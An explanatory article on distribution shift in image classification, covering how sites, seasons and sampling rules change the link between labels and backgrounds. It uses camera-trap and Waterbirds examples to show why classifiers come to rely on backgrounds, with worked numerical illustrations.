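# Distribution shift between image datasets from different places: changing links between labels and backgrounds, and why classifiers fail

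## What is a shift in the joint distribution of labels and backgrounds?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it is later applied to. In image classification, it often comes from a change of place. Camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that ecologists use to photograph wildlife, are a clear example. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. They trained a neural network on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it on other images from those ten and on images from nine cameras not used in training. The network misidentified the animal in 19% of images from the familiar cameras and 41% of images from the new ones, although the region and its species were the same.

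The usual explanation for why classifiers fail at new sites is that they rely on the background. A camera trap photographs the same scene over and over, and Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, describes models as learning to exploit that repetition. If most of the bobcats in the training images walk past one rock, the rock becomes evidence for "bobcat". The same problem occurs outside wildlife monitoring. When Beery and colleagues tested a commercial image tagger, its top label for a cow on an Alpine pasture was "cow", but its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal. The accuracy of newer, much larger models still depends heavily on the site. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, ran BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on biological data, at 546 cameras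 without adjusting it to any of them. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

### Labels, backgrounds and images

Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its label, the answer a classifier should give, such as "deer" or "fox". Let $z$ be a nuisance attribute, meaning a property of the image that does not define the label. "Background" is shorthand for any such attribute, including a hospital's scanner, a tissue stain or the lighting, as well as the grass or snow behind an animal. The source is the classifier's training dataset, and the target is the dataset or site where the classifier is then used. Each has its own joint distribution of label and background, $p(y, z)$, which gives how often each label occurs together with each background.

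The distribution of all three variables splits into factors:

$$p(y, z, x) = p(y)\, p(z|y)\, p(x|y, z)$$

One can read this equation as a way to produce a dataset by sampling an animal, then a background given the animal, then a picture given both. The equation follows from the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any dataset. To describe a particular shift, one must also assume which factors differ between source and target. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies families of datasets in which only $p(z|y)$, the distribution of backgrounds given the animal, differs. In its example, photographs mostly show cows on grass and penguins near snow, though either animal can appear elsewhere.

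A change in $p(y)$ means that some labels become more or less common. For example, the fox population might grow while foxes and deer each stay on the same backgrounds as before. A change in $p(z|y)$ means that the backgrounds for a given label change. For example, the number of deer might stay the same, but deer that used to stand mostly on grass now stand mostly on snow. A change in $p(x|y, z)$ means that pictures of the same animal on the same background look different, perhaps because a new sensor renders grass darker. How a change is classified depends partly on what $z$ includes. If $z$ includes the camera model as well as the ground cover, switching to the new sensor is a change in $p(z|y)$ instead.

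Much of the theory assumes that $p(x|y, z)$ stays fixed, which limits where it applies. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, build a correction method on this assumption and say the method is unlikely to help when images change in ways that $y$ and $z$ do not capture. Puli and colleagues also require every background in the family to have some chance of occurring with every label. This excludes unseen backgrounds, which occur in the target but nowhere in the source. The source has no pictures of these backgrounds from which to learn $p(x|y, z)$, so Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat them as a separate basic type of shift. A new camera location almost always brings an unseen background because no two scenes are identical, so the camera-trap failures above probably involve both new scenes and new pairings of animal and scene.

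### Two sites that differ only in the pairing

An invented example isolates the pairing. Two sites each supply 1,000 images of deer and foxes, on grass or on snow.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Deer on grass | 450 | 50 |
| Deer on snow | 50 | 450 |
| Foxes on grass | 50 | 450 |
| Foxes on snow | 450 | 50 |
| All deer / all foxes | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
| All grass / all snow | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 |
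| Match rate | 90% | 10% |

Sites A and B each have 500 images of deer and 500 of foxes, and at each site 500 images show grass and 500 show snow. Comparing only the species counts or only the background counts would therefore not reveal a difference. The datasets differ in $p(z|y)$: 90% of the deer at site A stand on grass, compared with 10% at site B, and the percentages are reversed for foxes.

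The match rate is the share of images whose background is the one typical of their label at site A. With the totals fixed at 500, it determines the whole table. At a match rate $m$, there are $500m$ deer on grass and $500(1-m)$ on snow, and $500m$ foxes on snow and $500(1-m)$ on grass. At 50%, every cell holds 250 images and the background carries no information about the animal. Puli and colleagues call a distribution nuisance-randomized when the label is independent of the nuisance, which here is the background.

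The link between deer and grass at site A is a spurious correlation, a link between label and nuisance attribute that holds in the source but need not hold in the target. Although it is called spurious, the link is real at site A, where a person guessing the animal from the ground alone would be right nine times in ten. No one can tell from site A's images and labels alone that this is the link that will break, because, as Puli and colleagues note, any single dataset has just one fixed relationship between images and labels. *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) proves that for any learning algorithm there is a family of datasets on which some predictor reaches 90% accuracy everywhere, but the algorithm, given images and labels from only one member, does no better than a coin flip on some other member. This worst-case result establishes that such families exist, but not how often real photographs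 behave like one.

The same pattern can arise in medicine. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025), in *A generalized approach to label shift*, describe a disease that affects 20% of people aged 40 or under and 40% of older people in the source population, but 10% and 50% in the target population. If both age groups are equally large in each population, the overall rate is 30% in both, and only the link between disease and age differs.

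### Why the two standard categories miss this change

Most work on distribution shift assumes one of two simpler changes, which involve only the image $x$ and the label $y$. Under covariate shift, the images change but the probability of each label given an image, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Under label shift, the label frequencies $p(y)$ change but the distribution of images for each label, $p(x|y)$, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia classifier that is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease and that flags 5% of patients in January. More patients are sick, but the X-rays of sick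 patients look the same as before. Each assumption is useful because it keeps one conditional distribution fixed, so the classifier can carry over what it learned about that distribution from source to target.

The two-site example breaks the label-shift assumption straightforwardly. The distribution of deer images is a mixture over backgrounds,

$$p(x|y) = \sum_z p(z|y)\, p(x|y, z),$$

and the weights in that mixture have gone from 90% grass to 10% grass. Meanwhile $p(y)$ is 50% at both sites, so there is no change in label frequency to correct for.

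Covariate shift requires $p(y|x)$ to stay the same across sites, but it can change when an image doesn't show the species clearly. Suppose a night image shows an animal on snow, with a blur that is equally likely for both species and hides everything that would tell them apart. The snow is then the only evidence. At site A, 50 of the 500 animals on snow are deer, so the probability of "deer" is 10%. At site B, 450 of the 500 are deer, so the probability is 90%. The best answer for the same pixels is therefore different at each site, which means $p(y|x)$ has changed. Such images are not unusual. Beery and colleagues list poor light, motion blur, occlusion and camouflage among the reasons camera-trap images can be hard even for people.

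However, if every image showed its animal clearly enough to determine the label, $p(y|x)$ would be 0 or 1 at both sites, and the move from site A to site B would technically be a covariate shift. A classifier that had learned to rely on the snow could still fail, because the definition concerns the true probabilities, which a trained classifier only approximates.

Sun and colleagues resolve the mismatch by treating each pair of label and background, $(y, z)$, as a single label. In their setting, neither standard assumption holds for $y$ alone, but label shift holds for the pair. For example, the frequencies of "deer on grass", "deer on snow", "fox on grass" and "fox on snow" change from 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% to 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%, while the distribution of pictures within each group stays the same. Methods for ordinary label shift then work, but someone has to record $z$ for at least some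 of the training images.

Some changes in $p(y, z)$ are also less harmful than they look. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk prove that if $p(x|y, z)$ and $p(y|z)$ stay fixed, the probability of each label given the image and its background does too, however much the background frequencies change. For example, in a snowy year site A might have 800 snow images and 200 grass images, with foxes still making up 90% of the animals on snow and 10% of those on grass. Only 180 of the 260 deer, or 69%, would then stand on grass, so $p(z|y)$ would have changed, but snow would be exactly as good a clue to "fox" as before. The damage at site B occurs because that clue is reversed there.

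### Groups and accuracy

A group is all images that share one combination of label and nuisance attribute, so the example has four groups. Average accuracy is the share of all test images that a classifier labels correctly, and worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The two can differ widely. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs placed on land or water backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. A standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images with the same pairing as the training data, but 60.0% on its worst group.

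That network came from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is the ordinary way to train a classifier. ERM picks the model parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average error on the $n$ source images,

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is on one image. Every image counts equally, so small groups count for little. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, of which 56 show waterbirds on land, and those 56 make up barely 1% of what ERM minimizes.

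Average accuracy is a weighted sum of group accuracies, $\sum_g w_g a_g$, where $w_g$ is the share of images in group $g$ and $a_g$ is its accuracy. If $p(x|y, z)$ stays fixed and nobody retrains the classifier, each $a_g$ is the same in the target as in the source and only the weights change. Re-pairing familiar labels with familiar backgrounds therefore cannot push average accuracy below worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues use the equivalent fact about worst-case loss. An unseen background removes this guarantee because it adds a group whose accuracy nobody has measured.

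In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the source, meaning images that the developers set aside before training. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) explains that this is the standard way to estimate a model's error. The method relies on training and test images coming from the same distribution. Out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on data from a different distribution, such as images from site B for a classifier trained at site A.

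The gap between the two may arise because the target is harder, rather than because of the shift, as Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. In their wheat example, a model trained to find wheat heads in European fields is tested on North American ones. If the plants grow more densely in North America, accuracy would be lower there even for a model trained on North American images. A cleaner comparison keeps the test images fixed and adds some target images to the training data. This requires many labelled target images, which people facing a shift usually lack.

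Researchers study two problems that differ in what data the developers have from the target. In domain generalization, the developers prepare a model for unseen targets without any data from them, as when a model trained on scans from a few hospitals is deployed at others. In domain adaptation, they adjust the model with data from the target, often images without labels. Lipton and colleagues stress that even adaptation is impossible in general without assumptions about what the source and target have in common. In the deer and fox example, domain generalization means using site A's 1,000 images to build a classifier that will work at whatever match rate the next site has. In domain adaptation, the developers also have site B's photographs and can try to infer from them that the match rate has dropped to 10%.

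## How do sites, seasons and sampling rules change the joint distribution?

In the two-site example, the match rate fell from 90% to 10% by construction. In real datasets, such changes come from where and when people took the photographs and which ones they kept. Place, time and selection can each alter any of the factors $p(y)$, $p(z|y)$ and $p(x|y, z)$, but in different ways.

### Sites

A camera trap stays in one place, so its images share one scene, and a constant scene can't help to tell that camera's deer from its foxes. The link between animal and background appears when someone pools several cameras. Suppose one camera overlooks a meadow and records 450 deer and 50 foxes, while another overlooks a snowfield and records 50 deer and 450 foxes. Together they supply exactly the 1,000 images of site A. More generally, if camera $s$ contributes a share $p(s)$ of the images, and animal and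 background are independent at each camera, the pooled dataset has

$$p(y, z) = \sum_s p(s)\, p(y|s)\, p(z|s).$$

When both the species mix and the background vary between cameras, this sum generally does not reduce to $p(y)\,p(z)$, so the background carries information about the animal. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call this confounding in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, meaning that the label and the nuisance attribute share a common cause, here the location. Pooling images from several hospitals can link a disease to a scanner in the same way.

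Real cameras vary in both respects. Beery and colleagues found a different distribution of species at each of their 20 locations, even though all were in the American Southwest. Vegetation can also change over short distances. *In the absence of a "landscape of fear"*, a study of lions, hyenas and cheetahs in Serengeti National Park, describes an area of 1,125 square kilometres that runs from dense woodland in the northwest to short-grass plains in the southeast. A species there that prefers woodland will mostly appear in front of trees.

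Some changes in the set of cameras are harmless. Running the meadow camera twice as long would do no more damage than the snowy year at site A, because nine in ten animals on grass would still be deer. Grass stops being a reliable clue for deer when the classifier moves to a meadow where foxes outnumber deer.

Equipment also varies with location. Beery and colleagues illustrate three locations, two with infrared cameras and one with a white flash. *Temporal partitioning and spatiotemporal avoidance among large carnivores* used images from a community programme in Tanzania that had a mix of xenon and infrared flashes across 56 cameras. If $z$ includes the flash, a species that happens to be common at the infrared cameras becomes linked to infrared images.

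Moving a model to a new site can change several factors at once. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, imagine a model that outlines brain tumours. Its developers train it on research scans, mostly of older patients, from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner, and hospitals then run it on 1.5-tesla scans of younger patients. The weaker scanner makes the same anatomy look different, and the younger patients have different brains and a different mix of tumour types.

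### Seasons

Even when a camera stays in one place, its surroundings change, as Jeon and colleagues measured at 546 camera traps. The formula for pooled cameras also applies to pooled months. If snow and foxes both become more common in winter, they will be correlated in a dataset that spans the year. Beery and colleagues took training images from even days and test images from odd days, because splitting the data at a single date introduced extra errors from seasonal changes in vegetation and species.

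Buildings are a simpler case than animals because they do not migrate. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (2026) selected one model for each month to find buildings in satellite images, then tested each model on the other months. The score was intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and real buildings divided by the total area they cover. Models trained on February or March images typically had median scores of 0.32 to 0.41 from February to October. The December model, trained on a snow-covered scene, scored 0.09 to 0.13 in almost every month. It scored only 0.19 in January and 0.17 in December, so the calendar month alone cannot explain its low scores. According to the paper, snow made buildings stand out from their surroundings, and the model fails on scenes with different snow or none.

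With wildlife, the species change along with the background. The Serengeti's 1.6 million migrating wildebeest, zebra and gazelle follow the seasonal rains onto the plains, so a camera there records the herds and the rainy-season vegetation together. The season can also affect whether a camera records anything. In Zakouma National Park in Chad, *Seasonal Dynamics of Resource Availability and Human Presence Shape Habitat Use* reports 47% fewer camera sites in the wet season than in the dry season and 75% fewer trap nights (nights on which a camera was working). Researchers could not reach most of the cameras, so batteries ran out, memory cards filled up and grass grew over the view. A dataset combining both seasons would have mostly dry-season backgrounds. It would also have fewer hyenas from the wet season, both because the cameras worked on fewer nights and because spotted hyenas seemed to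 use fewer sites then.

The effect of season on the species mix is hard to predict. The Zakouma researchers expected lions to use fewer of the sites in the wet season, because earlier work had found that lions spend less time in the park then. They instead estimated that lions used more of the sites in that season.

Researchers sometimes also change equipment with the season. The surveys in *Do Mesocarnivores Respond to the Seasonality in Management Practices* used one camera model in the wet season and another in the dry season, because the first kept failing in the heat. Every difference between the two models' images therefore coincides with the season. *Applying a random encounter model to estimate lion density from camera traps* reports that cameras in the Serengeti took three pictures per trigger, day and night, in the dry season, but only one per trigger at night in the wet season.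 If the daytime setting stayed at three, the settings alone would link nocturnal species to dry-season backgrounds. An animal that triggered the cameras equally often in both seasons would have three quarters of its images from the dry season if it were active only at night, but half if it were active only by day.

*WildFit* (2024), which also used Serengeti images, found that accuracy fell by 9–28% between the first and last parts of the data, and by 12–60% at three locations absent from training. A change of location seems to reduce accuracy more than the passage of time, but the comparison is rough because it includes only three new locations, and the first and last parts of a long series can differ in more than season.

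### Sampling rules

Even with place and season held constant, a dataset contains only the images that someone took and kept. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, complained that some datasets meant to represent the visual world had become closed worlds of their own. Bayes' rule gives the effect of selection on the joint distribution:

$$p(y, z | \text{selected}) = \frac{p(\text{selected} | y, z)\, p(y, z)}{p(\text{selected})} \propto p(\text{selected} | y, z)\, p(y, z).$$

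The denominator is the same for every group, so it only rescales the result. The groups' proportions change when images from some groups are more likely to be kept than images from others.

A hypothetical pool of 2,000 images has 500 each of deer on grass, deer on snow, foxes on grass and foxes on snow, so the animal and the background are independent. A collector who prefers typical pictures keeps each image of a deer on grass or a fox on snow with probability 0.9, and every other image with probability 0.1.

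| | In the pool | Probability of keeping | Expected number kept | Share of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer on grass | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 45% |
| Deer on snow | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 5% |
| Foxes on grass | 500 | 0.1 | 50 | 5% |
| Foxes on snow | 500 | 0.9 | 450 | 45% |

The expected numbers match every cell of site A's table. The animals favored neither kind of ground, and the whole correlation came from the collector's preferences.

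Collecting more images this way does not help. A pool of two million would yield about a million images with the same 90% match rate. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) states the general rule that larger samples tend to correct the chance errors of small samples, but not selection bias.

A preference for certain animals, or for certain backgrounds, does not by itself link the two. If $p(\text{selected}|y, z)$ is a product $a(y)\,b(z)$, animal and background remain independent in the dataset if they were independent in the pool. For example, a collector who keeps 90% of deer and 10% of foxes, whatever the ground, ends up with 450 deer and 50 foxes on each background. Deer are now far more common than foxes, but the background still doesn't help predict the animal. Castro and colleagues make a similar distinction in medicine. Selection by diagnosis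 alone, as when a dataset includes only patients admitted to hospital, changes how common each disease is. Selection by image and diagnosis jointly can create spurious associations, and they give a curated benchmark dataset as an example.

The photographer usually makes the first selection. Beery and colleagues note that people favour sharp, well-lit pictures with the subject in the centre. *OOWL500* (2021) observes that people photograph trees from all angles and distances, while dog pictures tend to be close-ups of faces. The resulting links between label and background can be about as strong as the one at site A. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) describes a cat-and-dog training set, taken from the MetaShift collection, in which 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors.

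Camera traps take pictures without a photographer. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) reports that the animals may be off-centre, blurred or badly lit, and that up to 70% of the photos at a location may have been triggered by something other than an animal, such as wind in the trees. But people still choose where and when the cameras run. The community programme in Tanzania placed its cameras mostly along trails or at water points, to photograph as many animals as possible. *Limited spatiotemporal niche partitioning among mesocarnivores in Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique* used images from only the late dry season, partly because there was less vegetation to hide the animals. That is sensible for studying behaviour, but it gives the park's wet-season backgrounds a selection probability of zero.

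Selection can also change $p(x|y, z)$, if the rule depends on details of the image beyond its label and background. Among images of the same animal on the same ground,

$$p(x | y, z, \text{selected}) = \frac{p(\text{selected} | x, y, z)}{p(\text{selected} | y, z)}\, p(x | y, z).$$

If a collector throws out blurred pictures, the remaining pictures of deer on grass will be sharper than such pictures usually are. Castro and colleagues give a medical example. Doctors biopsy only skin lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy-confirmed labels underrepresents harmless lesions that look harmless.

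Selecting images by their tags or captions narrows their variety less than having people look at the images and choose. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) tried to recreate ImageNet, a standard dataset for image classification, by selecting from 400 million captioned web images using only the captions. This method can favour certain captions, but it doesn't favour any image over another with the same caption. For ImageNet, selection depended on the images themselves. Images within an ImageNet class are more alike than those in the recreated class, and models trained on ImageNet were less accurate on the recreation, especially in classes with more varied images. The study attributes the greater similarity within ImageNet classes to selecting by image.

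Annotators also filter images when they decline to label the hard ones. In *Oh Deer, How Should I Handle This?* (2026), three people labeled 7,295 sets of ordinary and thermal drone images of deer. The visual cues vary with the season, and the annotators abstained more often on images from some months than from others. A team that discarded the unresolved images to improve label quality would therefore also remove some months' backgrounds more than others'.

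Developers can also use selection to weaken a correlation. For ObjectNet, workers photographed objects with varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, which was meant to make $p(z|y)$ similar for every object. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports 50,000 such images in 313 categories.

Site A's table can thus come from two pooled cameras or from one picky collector, and we can't tell which from the counts. A link that comes from the locations may reverse at a new location, whereas one that comes from the collector disappears when the classifier runs on unfiltered images, where the match rate is 50%. Snow is then useless as a clue, but it doesn't mislead the classifier as it does at site B.

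### Changed pairings and unseen backgrounds

Whatever the cause, the target may contain familiar backgrounds in new proportions or backgrounds that the source lacks. Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, treat these as separate building blocks of more complex shifts, and the reason is clearest in a common correction. If $p(x|y, z)$ stays fixed, developers can make the source resemble the target by giving each training image the weight

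$$w(y, z) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(y, z)}{p_{\text{source}}(y, z)}.$$

To match site B, each site A image of a deer on grass gets weight $0.05/0.45 = 1/9$, and each image of a deer on snow gets $0.45/0.05 = 9$. With those weights, site A's images have site B's joint distribution. If the target also has deer on sand, the denominator is zero because site A has no such images to reweight. The classifier then has to recognise deer on a background it has never seen, and Wiles and colleagues assume that it has at least seen several other backgrounds and can learn from them that the background is irrelevant.

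The correction also fails if the source includes both the label and the background but never together. For example, the training images might show foxes on snow and deer on grass, but no foxes on grass. Yang and colleagues list a benchmark of this kind, NICO++, whose smallest group has no training images.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose a measure for each kind of change. For a background that takes separate values, with source $p$ and target $q$, the measures are

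$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \text{ in one only}} |p(z) - q(z)|,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{z \text{ in both}} \sqrt{p(z)\, q(z)} \sum_y |p(y|z) - q(y|z)|.$$

The first, diversity shift, measures how much the datasets differ in backgrounds that only one of them has. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the links between labels and backgrounds change, for backgrounds that both datasets have. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Between sites A and B, diversity shift is 0 because both sites have grass and snow. For each background, the square root is 0.5 and the differences over the two animals add up to 1.6, so correlation shift is $\frac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8$.

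That result depends on how finely $z$ describes the background. If $z$ recorded the exact scene, down to the individual rocks, sites A and B would have no background in common. The same photographs would then have a diversity shift of 1 and a correlation shift of 0.

Ye and colleagues found that diversity shift dominates in a benchmark built from Beery and colleagues' camera traps, while correlation shift dominates in NICO, a dataset of objects in varied contexts. The animals' habitats may still have differed from camera to camera, because correlation shift covers only features that both datasets share. Ye and colleagues found their features by training a network to tell the datasets apart, a task for which the individual scene is very useful. Their definition also assumes equal label frequencies, so it leaves out differences in how common each species is.

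The two kinds of change can affect a classifier differently. On images of skin lesions, *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues* (2023) found that models learned valid features of the disease even from biased data, but still used spurious features when the test images contained them. Unfamiliar test images could reduce that reliance. A new background can cause errors of its own, but it may lack the familiar clue that would have misled the classifier.

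A new camera location usually brings both problems. The exact scene is new, while broader attributes such as grass, snow, darkness or infrared light are mostly familiar but occur with a different mix of animals. *The iWildCam 2020 Competition Dataset* (2020) describes a large collection with 441 training locations and 111 separate test locations across 12 countries, in which some of the 276 species appear only in the training images. Developers who know the new mix of species and broad backgrounds can reweight for it, but the training data still contain no images of the exact scene.

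Beery and colleagues checked whether the species mix could explain their classifier's losses. They judged it an unlikely cause because the overall distribution of species was similar at the familiar and new locations. That check compares $p(y)$ pooled over all the cameras in each group. As at sites A and B, $p(y)$ can match even when every species appears against a different background, so the check does not separate the effect of new scenes from the effect of new pairings between species and backgrounds.

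## Why does a classifier rely on the background, and when does that fail?

A classifier that relies on the background can be the best classifier for the site its training data came from. In the two-site example, suppose the animal's visible features, such as its ears and tail, point to the right species in 80% of images, whatever the background. These features then give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the species the animal resembles. The ground at site A, where the match rate is 90%, gives odds of 9 to 1.

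### The best classifier for site A

The two clues conflict when, for example, an animal at site A looks like a fox but stands on grass. Deer and foxes are equally common there, and the features are independent of the background given the species, so the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p(\text{deer} | \text{fox-like, grass})}{p(\text{fox} | \text{fox-like, grass})} = \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = \frac{9}{4}$$

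A fox-like animal on grass is a deer with probability 9/13, or 69%. By symmetry, a deer-like animal on snow is a fox with the same probability. The best classifier for site A therefore uses the background whenever the two clues conflict. When they agree, the background already gives the right choice, so the classifier can ignore the animal and always predict deer on grass and fox on snow.

| | Share of images at site A | Share of images at site B |
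|---|---|---|
| Both clues right | 72% | 8% |
| Only the animal's features right | 8% | 72% |
| Only the background right | 18% | 2% |
| Both clues wrong | 2% | 18% |

Adding the rows where the background is right shows that the best classifier for site A has an accuracy of 90% there but 10% at site B, which is worse than a coin flip. A classifier that used only the animal would score 80% at both sites. Researchers have proved that the best classifier for one site can also do worse than a coin flip at another under more general conditions.

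For any target, the classifier is right exactly when the background is the one typical of the label at site A, so its accuracy equals the target's match rate, $m$. It is more accurate than the animal-only classifier when $m$ is above 80% and less accurate when $m$ is below that.

More images from site A would not change this, because the classifier is already optimal there. Testing on held-out images from site A would make things worse, because developers would see one classifier score 90% and the other 80%, and would pick the first, which fails at site B. A weaker correlation between label and ground in the training data would have helped. If site A's match rate had been 70%, the ground would have given odds of only 7 to 3, less than the animal's odds of 4 to 1, so the best classifier would have relied on the animal and scored 80% everywhere.

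### The same trade-off in photographs

Real photographs show a similar trade-off. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a dataset built to separate the influence of the object from that of its background. The researchers took ImageNet photographs with an annotated box around the object and sorted them into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class. In some altered versions, they erased everything inside the box and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the remaining background. In others, they cut out the object with a segmentation algorithm and pasted it onto the background of another image.

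A network trained only on the erased images, which contain no object, correctly labelled 49% of the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Some of this accuracy may come from the size of the erased box, which indicates roughly how large the object was, since a network trained on objects against a black background scored 23% on the erased images. That still leaves much of the accuracy to be explained by the background itself.

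The pasted images allow a closer comparison with the two-site example. The table gives the accuracy of three networks with the same architecture.

| Test images | Trained on original photographs | Trained on objects pasted onto backgrounds of the same class | Trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% |
| Background from the same class | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
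| Background from a random class | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% |
| Background from one fixed wrong class | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% |
| Background only | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% |

The last two columns are the fairest comparison, because both networks trained on pasted images with rough edges and differ only in whether the background was informative during training. Compared with the network trained on random backgrounds, the one trained on informative backgrounds was 3 percentage points more accurate when the background matched the object, 20 points less accurate when the background was random, and 26 points less accurate when it consistently came from a wrong class. Like the animal-only classifier, the network trained on random backgrounds has nearly the same accuracy whichever background is behind the object.

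Xiao and colleagues also searched for backgrounds that would fool a standard network, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made it predict the background's class. Because these backgrounds were chosen to cause errors, that figure is a poor guide to how often a classifier would fail at an ordinary new site. With randomly chosen backgrounds, a network trained on a larger version of the dataset misclassified 24% of images. Some individual backgrounds still caused many errors. One from an insect photograph made the network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

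### Waterbirds, and reliance beyond what the data justify

In the calculation for site A, using the background is justified because the animal's features are unreliable. If those features indicated the correct label 99% of the time and the background did so 90% of the time, the best classifier would ignore the background whenever the two conflicted. Trained networks often use the background even in that case.

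Much of the evidence comes from the Waterbirds dataset, on which a standard network reached 97.3% average accuracy but 60.0% on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs along hand-annotated outlines and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the validation and test data, each kind of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. According to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), the validation set contains 1,199 images and the test set contains 5,794.

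The balanced test set has enough images of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them, but the 97.3% average weights each group by its share of the training data, so it describes performance at the training match rate. A classifier that used only the background would average 95% on that measure and score 0% on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The network scored 60.0% on its worst group, so it was clearly using the bird as well. That figure depends on how researchers tune the training. For ordinary training, *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) lists a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% when developers can use group labels to select the model and 66.4% when they cannot.

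Whether a classifier relies on the background too much depends on how much an optimal classifier would rely on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) sampled images from Waterbirds so that the bird predicted the label 99% of the time, and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose sharply on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on images where they conflicted. The accuracy of a statistically optimal classifier changed far less, so the strength of the correlation explains only part of the network's behaviour. Hermann and colleagues attribute the rest to availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the image, regardless of how well that feature predicts the label.

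They also tested this on artificial data in which they could set how predictive and how available each feature was. When two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one, and a large enough difference in availability could outweigh a difference in predictive power. Linear models showed little of this bias, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer produced it, and deeper networks were more biased.

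### Simple features come first

A background can be more available because it is simpler to recognise. A patch of blue can indicate water, but telling a gull from a crow in any pose takes a combination of shapes and textures. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measure a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs one straight cut is simpler than one that needs several because its values alternate between the classes.

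One study tested networks on images with a handwritten digit, 0 or 1, stacked above a photograph of a car or a truck. Each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle, so either half of the image was enough to identify the label. Four common architectures all reached 100% accuracy by using the digit. Swapping the vehicles at random between images did not change their accuracy, but swapping the digits lowered it to chance. A network could still reach 95.4% accuracy using the vehicles alone.

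Here the digit was both simpler and slightly more predictive. In a further experiment on artificial data, the simple feature could predict the label only 95% of the time, while each of several complex features could predict it perfectly. The networks still relied only on the simple feature and scored about 95%. Networks trained without it learned the complex features and scored 100%. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that spurious features such as backgrounds tend to be simple, which would explain their large influence.

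A proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, shows how the simple feature can crowd out the other. The true label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, so neither input is informative by itself. A third input, the spurious one, equals the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. Training a two-layer network then goes through two main phases:

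1. The third input predicts the label directly, so the network's weights on it grow exponentially fast.
2. The network soon classifies most examples correctly and by a wide margin. Such examples contribute little to further updates, so learning slows down while the network has still barely learned the pair of inputs.

The proof covers very strong correlations, in which $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In that limit, accuracy approaches 100% on examples that follow the correlation and 0% on the exceptions. For a constant $\lambda$, as with the 10% of exceptions at site A, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

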